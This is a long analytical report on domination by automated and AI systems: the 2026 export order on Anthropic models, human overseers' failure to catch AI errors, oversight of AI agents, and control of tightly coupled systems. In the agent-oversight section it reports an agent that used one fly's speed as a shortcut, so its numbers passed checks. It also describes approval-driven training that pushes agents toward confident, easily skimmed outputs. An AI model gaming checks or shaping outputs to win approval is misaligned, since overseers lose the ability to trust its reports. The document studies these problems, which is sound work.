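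Anthropic could contest the order by applying for a licence, negotiating, or going to court, although American courts usually defer to the government on export controls. Its customers and foreign staff had no obvious procedure for contesting it themselves. American customers could at least vote against the administration later, which people abroad could not do. Pettit thinks that peoples should be free from domination by one another as well as by their own governments, but foreign users of these models had no such protection.

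The government had not published the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Anthropic said that the order cited national security authorities, and that officials were concerned about reported ways to "jailbreak" the models, or get around their safeguards against misuse. Security is a common reason in Pettit's sense, since almost everyone accepts that it is relevant. But the public could not check whether the evidence justified cutting off every foreigner.

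The reasons for lifting the order were hardly clearer. Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that the company had added safeguards. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* notes that it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. Other developers therefore could not tell what would prompt a similar letter to them. This gave them a reason to stay on good terms with the administration, which is the kind of deference that Pettit's tests are meant to detect.

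Defenders of the order argue, with good reason, that if attackers could get around the safeguards of a model that is good at hacking, they might do great damage before a court scheduled a hearing. Publishing the evidence could also teach others how to get around the safeguards. Without the order, people would still have been subject to unchecked power, because Anthropic would have decided by itself whether to keep the models available, and the possible victims of an attack had no control over Anthropic.

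This justifies a power to act fast and some secrecy at the start, but it does not explain why officials could not publish the terms of the order, give it an end date, or show the evidence to an independent judge afterwards. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments. In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), it asked for a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The company has an interest in such a process, but so does anyone who might lose access to a service they depend on. The order lasted only 18 days, which limited the harm, but the government still has the power to issue another.

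### The case for rule by automation

The benefits director and the Commerce Secretary both have discretion, meaning they can decide cases as they see fit. Sparks and Jayaram argue that automation could reduce domination by removing that discretion. Someone has to interpret a law to apply it. For example, a police officer may search people on "reasonable suspicion", and courts will often defer to the officer's opinion of what is reasonable. Even if citizens had an equal say in making that law, the person being searched would still depend on the officer's will.

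An automated system has no will, so on Pettit's account it can't dominate anyone. It applies the same rule to everyone, and people who know the rule can plan around it. The argument works well for the office's simple income rule. A caseworker who may waive the rule has power over every claimant who asks her to. If software applies a published limit to everyone, claimants have no reason to try to please anyone at the office.

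The obvious objection is that software carries out the will of the people who design it. Sparks and Jayaram reply that even a selfish ruler has less power if he must lay down general rules in advance, because people then know where they stand. They add that an automated system can avoid transmitting its designers' will under the same conditions as a law:

- The people's representatives, or officials to whom they delegate the task, put the system in place.
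- People can contest its decisions, by appealing to a person or to another automated system.
- The system gives weight only to factors that everyone can accept.

A bank's automated loan system might meet none of these conditions and so simply serve the bankers' interests. Because automation reduces domination in some circumstances and increases it in others, Hamilton sees no conflict between this argument and his own view that AI threatens republican freedom.

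The conditions are harder to meet than they look, because designers still have considerable discretion over which records to trust and how to count irregular earnings. Sparks and Jayaram assume that the criteria stay the same from one case to the next, which is reasonable for a statute but not for software that a supplier updates every month. An engineer who can change the rule overnight can harm every claimant at once, whereas a spiteful caseworker can harm only those whose cases she handles. Automation will reduce domination only if changing the software is as slow and public as changing a regulation.

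Sparks and Jayaram themselves suspect that anyone would feel uneasy if a machine sent them to prison, even if the sentence was just. They tentatively suggest that this is because people can criticise a machine but can't sensibly blame or resent it, whereas a judge is open to the defendant's judgement. They are not sure how much this matters. An appeal to a human official would restore some of that relationship. It would also bring back some discretion, as they acknowledge, but the first decision would still not depend on anyone's will.

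### Could some group always interfere?

If having power over people is enough to dominate them, even without using it, then nobody may ever be free. Simpson imagines a slave with three kind masters. No master is strong enough to interfere with the slave on his own, but any two could do so together. Simpson argues that the slave is still at their mercy, and that everyone who lives among other people is in the same position, because some group could always join forces against them. The state doesn't solve this problem, because if the people are strong enough to resist a government that tries to dominate them, they are also strong enough to dominate any individual.

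Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, answer that people who might form a team do not yet have a team's abilities. Their example is a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Any two of her neighbours are strong enough to overpower her together, and two might want to. But each would have to know that the other wanted to, and they would need an obvious plan, such as a time and place. In a healthy society, even asking another neighbour is risky. Without both the shared knowledge and the plan, they can't attack her together and so do not dominate her.

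In a café in the American South in the early twentieth century, the white customers all know that if one of them orders a Black customer to leave, the others will help throw him out. They dominate him even if they let him stay. Citizens can meet the same conditions when they resist an abusive government, because it is common knowledge in a healthy democracy that others will support a protest, but this does not give them a shared plan for attacking a random individual.

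The answer preserves the ideal, but it makes a person's freedom depend on how hard it is for others to join together against them. Lovett and Pettit say that three masters do not dominate the slave until they reach an understanding. But they admit that the masters might easily reach one, and that the slave could have good reason to fear them before they do.

Digital systems can make it much easier for institutions to combine against someone. A benefits office, a tax authority and a bank with separate paper files would need meetings and letters to act together against a troublesome journalist. If they share a database in which one flag freezes her money at all three, they already have a plan for acting together, and everyone who uses the system knows it. That makes them what Lovett and Pettit call a capable team, even if none of them wishes her harm. Engineers recommend keeping systems separate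 to stop faults from spreading, and this separation therefore also protects people from those who run the systems.

Simpson concludes that freedom depends partly on civic virtue, and Pettit agrees that laws achieve little unless people are brave enough to insist on their rights. But they disagree about whether a powerful person's good character can ever replace an outside check. Relying on character would be reckless in a system with thousands of users and a changing staff.

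### A test for the people who govern a system

In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, Lazar (2024) argues that people can properly exercise power through algorithms if that power serves justified ends, follows legitimate procedures and is held by those with the authority to use it. Combined with Pettit's account, this suggests five questions to ask about each power separately, such as the power to stop a payment, change the software or switch it off. The same office may meet the standard for one power and fail it for another.

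1. What is the worst that the holder of this power could do if he or she became hostile?
2. Do the people subject to the power share in controlling its holder?
3. Must the holder give reasons that all sides accept as relevant, with evidence that someone independent can check?
4. Can people who lose out get both the decision and the rule changed, in time to prevent serious harm?
5. Would a narrower power do the job?

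| | Director under an independent tribunal | Supplier who can update the software at will | US government in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | A wrongful stop that the tribunal reverses within a week | Thousands of people lose their income overnight | A model disappears for as long as officials choose |
| Shared control | Yes, through the elected council | No, unless the office can reject updates | For American voters, but not for users abroad |
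| Reasons | Given for every stop | None that claimants can see | National security, on unpublished evidence |
| Challenge | Payments continue during the appeal | Only after the harm | Some options for Anthropic, few for its users |
| Narrower power | A daily cap on stops | Updates only after a test and a notice period | A published order that soon expires |

Shared control and public reasons take time, so a test that always required them in advance would rule out emergency action. The benefits office could allow an inspector to halt its software immediately, without a hearing, provided that payments continue, she publishes her reasons within days, and the halt ends after two weeks unless a court extends it. Under these conditions, a hostile inspector could do little damage. Removing her power altogether would leave claimants at the mercy of the supplier.

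## Do human overseers catch the errors they are asked to catch?

An inspector's power to halt the benefits software is useful only if someone notices when the software goes wrong, and the office relies on its caseworkers for that. In experiments, people in the caseworkers' position catch from about a fifth to about four-fifths of errors, depending on who they are, the kind of error and how much they trust the system.

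### Why watching an automated system is hard

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described the tasks that automation leaves to the operator of an industrial process. The operator has to monitor the automatic system and, if it fails, take over or call someone more experienced. Taking over requires manual skill, and diagnosing the fault requires an understanding of the process. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and the output swings around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so operators become less prepared to take over as the automation becomes more reliable.

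The same could happen at the benefits office. A caseworker who spent ten years assessing claims by hand may know that a school cook earns nothing in August. A colleague who joined after the office adopted the software may never have assessed one by hand, and the more experienced caseworker will gradually forget how.

Overseers can lose attention as well as skill. In *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem*, John Zerilli and colleagues use "the control problem" to mean the tendency of people who supervise a reliable system to become "complacent, over-reliant or unduly diffident". In a conference talk, Zerilli (2019) distinguished automation bias from automation complacency, in which people assume the system is infallible and stop monitoring it. A complacent caseworker stops opening the tax record, while one with automation bias opens it, sees an income below the limit, and decides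 she must have misread it.

This gets worse as the system becomes more reliable, because errors become rarer. If one stop in ten is wrong, a caseworker who reviews 45 cases a day encounters four or five errors daily. If one in a thousand is wrong, she encounters one about every 22 working days, and she comes to see checking as pointless because almost every case she reviews is correct.

Reliable software is still better for claimants, even if reviewers catch a smaller share of its errors. If 10% of stops are wrong and alert reviewers catch 80% of the errors, 2% of stops are wrong after review. If only 1% are wrong to begin with, the rate is at most 1% even if the reviewers catch nothing. But an office with reliable software shouldn't count its reviewers as much of a safeguard, especially against a sudden fault.

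### When a trusted system goes wrong

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues tested 27 radiologists for automation bias. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms using suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product but that the researchers had made up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

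| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a great deal, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The numbers don't carry over directly to hospitals, because the study measured how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice rather than how they work with a real product. Another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that had similar results. Correct AI advice made their decisions much more accurate, but incorrect advice made them less accurate than with no advice.

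*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether physicians would notice an AI that was breaking down. With the AI's advice, 48 physicians classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They were told that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests. It was right about 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the picture of the heartbeat shown with each sound also came from a different recording, which should have been a further warning.

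The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The AI was always wrong in the last block, so they must have overruled it more than half the time. But half of the physicians had also classified each recording before seeing the AI's advice, and the accuracy of these unaided answers did not decline significantly. Physicians with the advice did worse than the AI would have done alone in the first block, and worse than physicians alone from the second block on.

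Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for successful oversight. A person and an AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. While the AI performed well, the 48 physicians using it did no better than the AI alone. Once it performed badly, they did worse than physicians alone. Afterwards, only six mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 did so when asked directly about changes.

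The physicians' confidence in their own judgement fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the AI's claimed accuracy of 96% led the physicians to doubt themselves instead of the machine. This would be the diffidence that Zerilli and colleagues describe.

The experiment has limits. Eighteen of the 48 participants were final-year medical students and only 11 were experienced doctors, although experience made no difference to the results. Participants saw no patient and had no other medical information. The AI broke down faster and more completely than most real systems would, so a real fault might do less damage but would probably be harder to notice.

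### The errors that reviewers miss

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people in the United States check greenhouse gas emissions figures. Each screen showed a table from a company report and a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI." The researchers wrote the statements themselves, so they knew which were wrong and why.

Reviewers caught 82% of the errors in which the figure had a wrong digit and about 77% of those in which it came from the wrong row or column, but only 31% of those that required understanding the rules about which emissions count. Errors in benefits decisions are often of this last kind. Anyone can see that a rent of £7,000 a month should have been £700, but a caseworker has to know the rules on shared tenancies to see that the software has applied them wrongly.

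Among the 1,230 participants who had completed a survey a week earlier, those who were more sceptical of AI were more accurate because they let fewer errors through, though they also rejected more correct statements. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that an office could improve its reviews by making its staff more sceptical. The participants were online workers earning about £2 for the task, with no stake in the emissions figures.

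Giving reviewers access to other sources can backfire. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 difficult questions about law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. For each question, the participants saw an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then researched online for about 20 minutes. The research made them more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues think the participants may have gained confidence whenever they found support for any of the answer's claims. A caseworker could similarly confirm that a claimant has moved house and become more confident that she committed fraud.

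Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answer. They were right 73% of the time, about as often as the 106 freelancers who saw one, and two of them scored higher than any of the freelancers. Ten people are too few to prove much. The researchers also chose questions on which most participants had no expertise, whereas caseworkers are supposed to know benefits law.

A recommendation can also be unfair. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* tested whether professionals would correct for this. In 2023, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums or played a trust game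 for money, and the professionals earned more if they picked someone who had performed well.

One group of professionals decided alone. A second group had a "fair" AI that did not use gender or nationality, and a third had a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on this AI could lead them to discriminate, but they followed it as often as the second group followed the fair one. The professionals who decided alone favoured women and Germans. The fair AI removed the gender difference but not the preference for Germans. Those with the generic AI discriminated against women and Italians.

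Even so, when the AI rated one applicant clearly above the other, participants chose the better-rated one only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take an algorithm's advice, rather than automation bias, but people who distrust a system can still pick up its prejudices.

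A high override rate is therefore poor evidence of good oversight. A caseworker who rejects four stops in ten looks independent, but she may be rejecting the wrong ones. In interviews with 13 of the professionals, participants asked for feedback on their decisions and clearer guidance on when to override the AI. They also said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, so a reviewer may notice a problem and still let it through.

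### Evidence in favour of human reviewers

Most of these participants were doing an unfamiliar task or working in a simulation, so the results may be too pessimistic. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) compared nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not. The four that did not all tested experts on tasks from their own work. Many of the others used paid online workers, for example to judge whether a criminal would reoffend, or gave experts tasks they would never do in their jobs. The evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did familiar work. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that people with no stake in a task do the minimum.

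This is a plausible explanation, but the studies' tasks also differed in difficulty. Most of the studies that found bias asked people to predict the future, which is harder than checking a fact. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to give the same task to experts and outsiders. The mammogram results also count against a strong version of the first explanation, since reading mammograms is radiologists' own work, although no patient's health depended on the answers.

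People have also stopped serious failures in real life. The best-known example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in September 1983 correctly judged a satellite warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than the five missiles on his screen, and ground radar had not confirmed them. He had a good reason to doubt the system and evidence from outside it, which many reviewers lack. His case shows that a reviewer can make an enormous difference, but not how often reviewers succeed, because nobody has counted the similar cases in which they failed.

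Benefits caseworkers should do better than online workers because they know the rules and care about the claimants. That advantage will last only as long as they keep their expertise, and it helps little if they have no time to apply it.

### How many errors can four caseworkers catch?

When caseworkers had to confirm all 1,000 daily stops, they had less than two minutes for each. Suppose the office instead lets most stops take effect without a review, so that its staff can examine some of them properly. Suppose also that 50 of the 1,000 stops are wrong, half as many as in the earlier examples. Each of the four caseworkers has six hours a day for reviews, and a review takes eight minutes. Together they can review

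4 × 360 ÷ 8 = 180 cases a day.

If the office picks these 180 at random, about 180 × 0.05 = 9 of them will be wrongful stops. At a detection rate of 60%, which lies between the best and worst rates in the emissions experiment, the caseworkers catch about five of the 50 wrongful stops, and the other 45 households lose their payments.

Better reviewers would barely change this. If the caseworkers never made a mistake, they would still catch only nine, because the other 41 wrongful stops never reach them. Other changes do more:

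| Arrangement | Cases reviewed | Wrongful stops among them | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection, eight minutes each, 60% detection | 180 | 9 | 5 | 45 |
| The same, but 16 minutes each and 90% detection | 90 | 4 or 5 | 4 | 46 |
| Eight caseworkers, eight minutes each, 60% detection | 360 | 18 | 11 | 39 |
| Four caseworkers review the riskiest cases, which contain 30 of the errors | 180 | 30 | 18 | 32 |
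| A cap of 200 stops a day, with random selection | 180 | 9 | 5 | 5 |

Caseworkers who get twice as long for each case catch slightly fewer errors overall unless the office also hires more staff. Reviewing every stop for eight minutes would take 23 caseworkers, and if they caught 60% of the errors, they would still miss 20 a day.

Risk-based selection catches more than three times as many errors with the same staff, but only if the office can tell which stops are doubtful. If it relies on the software's own confidence ratings, it will miss errors that were rated high-confidence, such as the one about the woman who left a violent partner. The office could use separate warning signs, such as a shared tenancy or irregular earnings. It could also choose cases by how much harm a mistake would do.

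The cap again reduces the harm most, but the office will also stop fewer of the payments it should stop. How many wrongful stops to accept in order to catch those payments is a political question that better reviews can't settle.

The table also omits the valid stops that reviewers cancel by mistake. Of the 180 randomly selected cases, 171 are valid stops. If caseworkers wrongly reject 5% of those, they cancel about nine valid stops a day and only five wrongful ones. With risk-based selection, they would cancel more wrongful stops (18) and slightly fewer valid ones (seven or eight).

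### Overseeing AI agents

Stopping someone's benefits is a single decision, but an AI agent may take dozens of steps to complete one task, and an overseer has to follow them as they happen or reconstruct them later. Data & Society gives the example of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. Researchers asked it which two cities where US presidents were born are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages to answer, producing a 7,230-word log that would take a person half an hour to read at 240 words a minute.

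From such cases and fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Data & Society derive four conditions for effective oversight:

- **Knowledge:** overseers understand what the system can do and how it tends to fail.
- **Observation:** they can see and interpret what it is doing, including the steps between the request and the result.
- **Control:** they can direct how it works, for instance by limiting the data and tools it may use.
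- **Intervention:** they can pause, redirect or undo its work before errors build up.

Intervention depends on the other three, because a pause button is useless to someone who can't tell when to press it. Yet in the systems that Data & Society observed, builders put most effort into intervention and some into control. Adding a request for approval is easier than designing a clear account of what an agent has done.

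One laboratory case shows why it matters to observe how an agent works. Biologists testing whether agents could do routine analysis asked one to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged those results, but it used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the final numbers fell within the permitted range. A less typical fly would have produced a wrong result. The team discovered the shortcut only by reviewing how the agent had reached its answer.

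Overseers can sometimes catch errors without reading everything. In another task, an agent had to classify the leg movements of a walking fly. Flies move their left and right legs alternately when walking, so the lead researcher plotted both and checked that one line rose as the other fell. If the lines didn't alternate, something had already gone wrong. The benefits office could similarly chart each claimant's monthly income against the legal limit.

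A quick check like this still misses some errors. Two of the laboratory's programming languages number video frames differently, one starting at zero and the other at one. An agent that overlooks this attaches every label to the wrong frame, but the chart still looks reasonable. These biologists were also experts who had set out to test agents and designed the tasks themselves. Their experience shows what good oversight takes, and most users of agents will have less time and knowledge.

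Extending Bainbridge's argument, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseers also get worse the longer they do the job. When an agent repeatedly asks for approval, they argue, people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Because the agent does the work, its users also practise less and lose the skills they need to judge that work, or never acquire them. Passi also co-wrote the laboratory study, so the two works are not fully independent.

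Developers often use people's approval to train or evaluate AI systems, which didn't happen in the factories Bainbridge wrote about. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training can lead agents to produce more confident summaries and simpler plans, which make careful review even harder. This can happen without any developer wanting it, as long as approval counts as a sign of success.

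Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will learn how far to trust agents as they did with search engines. They argue that a search engine only returns documents for the user to assess, whereas an agent acts, and its user has to keep track of a plan while it unfolds. They also doubt that people will have time to adapt, because agents are improving so quickly.

Each step of the argument is plausible, but the evidence for the whole is thin. Mitchell and colleagues present no new experiment, and much of their evidence concerns the use of AI in general. One study they cite found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which is a different activity from supervising an agent. To support the claim properly, researchers would need to test the same overseers before and after months of work. It is also unclear whether oversight itself causes the loss of skill.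 If people lose skills because they no longer do the underlying work, an office could prevent much of the loss by having them do some of that work.

### Which remedies have researchers tested?

Several obvious ways of improving oversight have done little in experiments:

| Remedy | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers decide before they see the AI's advice | Schlicker and colleagues, 48 physicians | No overall benefit. When the AI was always wrong, they were right 52% of the time, against 65% for those who saw the advice first |
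| Reviewers who reject an answer must supply the right one | Beck and colleagues, 2,784 people | Fewer corrections, but accuracy of 68% against 66% without the requirement |
| A bonus for the most accurate reviewers | Beck and colleagues, the same people | No meaningful effect |
| Reviewers read arguments for both answers | Recchia and colleagues, 192 people | More accurate when the AI was wrong, but no overall benefit |
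| The AI suggests questions to research | Recchia and colleagues, 106 people | No overall benefit |
| The AI ignores gender and nationality | Gaudeul and colleagues, 1,411 professionals | Less gender bias, but no less bias by nationality |

The result for deciding first is the most surprising, because Green and others had considered the method promising. Ziadeh and Knoche also cite studies in which people used AI more appropriately and decided more accurately when they formed their own view before seeing its advice. The physicians' experiment was small and unusual, so it justifies testing the method in each workplace before relying on it, but not abandoning it.

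People who had to enter the right figure when rejecting a statement made fewer rejections, apparently to save effort. They let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct statements, so their accuracy did not suffer. If a caseworker can confirm a stop with one click but has to write a paragraph to reject it, the office should expect more confirmations. It could ask for a short reason in both cases, so that neither choice is easier.

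The bonus was only 75 pence, paid to the top tenth of participants, and a larger one might work better. But in part of the freelancers' experiment, Recchia and colleagues paid $15 for most correct answers, and online research still made people more confident in wrong answers. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias either, and can even increase trust in wrong recommendations.

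Mitchell and colleagues list many other measures, including regular breaks, work without AI to maintain skills, and a rule that reviewers must not benefit from approving. They draw these from earlier research but do not test them on people who oversee agents. One of the most useful is planting known errors. Suppose the benefits office adds five invented wrongful stops to the 180 cases each day. After 20 working days, it has planted 100, and if caseworkers have caught 60, their estimated detection rate is 60%. The invented cases have to resemble real mistakes, because easier ones, such as wrong digits, would make the estimate too high. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could use to judge staff instead of improving the reviews.

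Some problems are easier to detect across many cases than in individual ones. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers may be better placed than a busy physician to notice a malfunction, because they can compare results across many patients. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) likewise calls for a shift from individual overseers to a system that checks both people and AI. If a fault doubles the share of stopped claimants who share a tenancy from 2% to 4%, a caseworker with 45 cases a day will see about one more of them than usual and not suspect a fault, while someone who looks at all 1,000 stops will see 40 instead of 20 every day.

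## Can fast, interconnected infrastructure be kept within limits?

An analyst who looks at all 1,000 payments the benefits office stops each day can notice a fault in its software, but may miss one that arises between organisations. Suppose the software wrongly stops a tenant's payment and she falls behind on her rent. Her landlord reports the arrears to the housing agency, whose records feed back into the benefits software. The software treats the arrears as a sign of fraud and flags her flatmate too. Every system has followed its own rules, and nobody sees that the software's first mistake led to the second flag.

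### Ashby's law of requisite variety

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and early cyberneticist, proved in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) that there is a limit to how well anyone can regulate a system. He starts with a game between two players, D for disturbance and R for regulator. D picks a row of a table, R sees the row and picks a column, and the letter where they meet is the outcome.

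| | Response α | Response β | Response γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbance 1 | b | a | c |
| Disturbance 2 | a | c | b |
| Disturbance 3 | c | b | a |

R can always get outcome a by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. R can also force b or c every time, so R has complete control.

A fourth disturbance would add a row to the table. If any one response must turn different disturbances into different outcomes, no column can contain the same letter twice. The letter a already appears in all three columns, so it can't appear in the new row, and no response by R to the fourth disturbance can produce a.

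The general proof works the same way. Each outcome can appear only once per column, so with R responses it can appear at most R times in the whole table. One outcome can therefore cover at most R disturbances, and covering all D of them takes at least

D ÷ R outcomes.

If a system can go wrong in 1,000 different ways and its operators have 10 different responses, they cannot limit it to fewer than 1,000 ÷ 10 = 100 outcomes. They can reach that minimum only if the responses happen to suit the failures and they never choose badly. With 20 responses the minimum would be 50, and they would need 1,000 to reduce it to one.

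Ashby preferred to measure variety, meaning the number of distinct possibilities, by its logarithm. The division then becomes a subtraction:

variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of responses.

In base 10 the example becomes 3 − 1 = 2, and 10² is again 100. The logarithmic form connects the law to communication theory, which also measures information in logarithms. Ashby concluded that a regulator's capacity as a communication channel limits how much it can regulate. If a director learns only whether each day was good or bad, she can use only two responses, even if she has a hundred available.

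No experiment or invention can overturn the law, because it is about how letters can fit into a table. But whether a real system meets the law's condition is a factual question, and many systems don't.

### Why the law limits mastery but not governing

One way to get better results is to respond in more varied ways. An office can train its staff to handle more kinds of fault, or let local managers act without asking headquarters. The other way is to let fewer disturbances in. Ashby compares a fencer, who has to watch an opponent and meet each thrust with a different parry, with a tortoise, whose shell keeps all sorts of bites and blows from having much effect.

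In *The Law of Requisite Variety*, on Principia Cybernetica Web, Heylighen and Joslyn subtract a further term from the minimum to account for this kind of buffering. If a buffer makes every group of ten disturbances have the same effect, 1,000 disturbances count as only 100, and ten responses may be able to hold the outcomes to ten. They therefore reject a popular version of the law, in which a controller always needs at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces. For example, a bacterium can only speed up or slow down its random movements, but this is usually enough for it to find food and escape poisons.

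The disturbances may also be less varied than they seem. If 900 of the benefits software's 1,000 faults come from misreading shared tenancies, one rule can deal with all 900. Ashby calls such a regularity a constraint, and thinks a regulator that can neither gain capacity nor change the task can succeed only by finding one.

He also mentions that a regulator can accept a wider range of outcomes. He calls this solution "somewhat trivial", but it is the most important one for governing. A director who wants mastery wants one particular result in each case, so she has failed if 100 results remain possible. A council that only wants to make sure nobody loses their home can succeed with 100 possible results, as long as everyone keeps their home in all of them.

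The law does not apply to a halt. If the office suspends the software and pays everyone the last confirmed amount, all 1,000 faults lead to the same outcome, so officials don't need to know which fault has occurred. The column for "halt" contains the same letter in every row, which breaks the condition the proof depends on. However, the office also pays some people who are not entitled to the money, and the halt is useless if the fault has reached the fallback too.

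Ashby's law of requisite variety does not protect people from domination. Ashby wrote that although people called Hitler's control of Germany total, his power to regulate it amounted to "just 1 man-power". He said this claim still had to be tested. Even if he was right, a dictator who cannot steer a country towards the results he wants can still have anyone in it arrested.

### Are some accidents normal?

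Ashby's table leaves out time, and operators often have very little. The American sociologist Charles Perrow made time central in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his study of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve there stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel showed only that the plant had sent the valve a signal to close, but the operators took it to mean the valve was shut. They believed the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply.

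Perrow explains such accidents by two properties:

- **Complex interactions:** parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't see or quickly understand.
- **Tight coupling:** one step follows another fast and in a fixed order, with little slack in which to stop or improvise.

A university has complex interactions but loose coupling, since a department can postpone an exam. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. Perrow thought that a system with both complex interactions and tight coupling, such as a nuclear plant, will sooner or later have a serious accident, however hard its staff try. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the kind of system it is, not because they happen often. Extra safety devices may not help, because they can also interact with other parts.

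Perrow also doubted that one organisation could manage both unexpected interactions and tight coupling. Unexpected interactions call for people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling calls for central command and drilled responses.

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at the University of California, Berkeley, studied air traffic control, a power company and US Navy aircraft carriers. They called these high-reliability organisations because they had far fewer accidents than one would expect from such dangerous work. On a carrier, planes take off and land moments apart on a crowded deck, and the crew change constantly and include many very young people. Routine work follows a strict hierarchy, but when the pace rises, decisions move to whoever knows most about the problem, and even the most junior sailor on deck can stop a landing. The crew also train constantly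 and treat small mistakes as warnings.

This answers the dilemma well, but it does less to settle whether accidents are inevitable. Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of US nuclear weapons. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear on the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into an order to launch nuclear-armed fighters, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them. Sagan concluded that the record of near misses fitted Perrow's theory better, though defenders of high reliability theory can point out that the officer stopped the planes.

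A clean record cannot settle the matter either, because a system with a 1% chance of disaster each year has a 74% chance of getting through 30 years without one. The engineer Nancy Leveson and her colleagues object to the Berkeley research for a different reason. They argue that air traffic control is safe partly because its designers made it loosely coupled, by dividing the sky into sectors and keeping planes well apart. If so, its success doesn't refute Perrow, but it shows that people can sometimes redesign a tightly coupled system before it fails.

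### The flash crash and market circuit breakers

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by almost 1,000 points and recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. The two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, took almost five months to publish an explanation.

According to their joint report, an investment firm wanted to sell about $4.1 billion of futures contracts tied to the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. It used a program that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly sold them to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. This trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster. Prosecutors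 later charged a trader in London with placing large fake orders that day. Researchers still disagree about how much each factor mattered.

The case fits Perrow's theory closely. The program worked as its users had instructed, as did the traders' computers for the most part, but together they formed a loop that nobody had designed and that ran faster than anyone could follow.

A simple limit interrupted the fall when the futures exchange's automatic safeguard paused trading for five seconds at 2:45:28. Prices then steadied and began to rise. They might have recovered anyway, but the safeguard could at least act without anyone knowing why prices were falling. But it did not cover shares, and more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from their earlier values, some at a cent a share. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

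Exchanges already had circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically when prices fall by a set amount. They were introduced in 1988, after the crash of October 1987, but the fall in 2010 was too small to trigger them. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) say in *Who Can Say No?* that the advantage of circuit breakers is that people agree on the threshold while they are calm rather than in a panic.

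After the flash crash, regulators introduced pauses for individual securities and lowered the thresholds for the whole market. A 7% fall in the S&P 500 now stops trading for 15 minutes, as does a 13% fall, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day. Circuit breakers have since had mixed results:

| Event | What the breakers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 24 August 2015 | 1,278 pauses in 471 securities in one day | Many funds traded far below the value of the shares they held, partly because pauses made those shares hard to price |
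| China, January 2016 | Closed the market on two days in its first week of use | Regulators suspended the system after four days |
| United States, March 2020 | Four market-wide halts of 15 minutes | Trading resumed in an orderly way each time, and no second halt followed |

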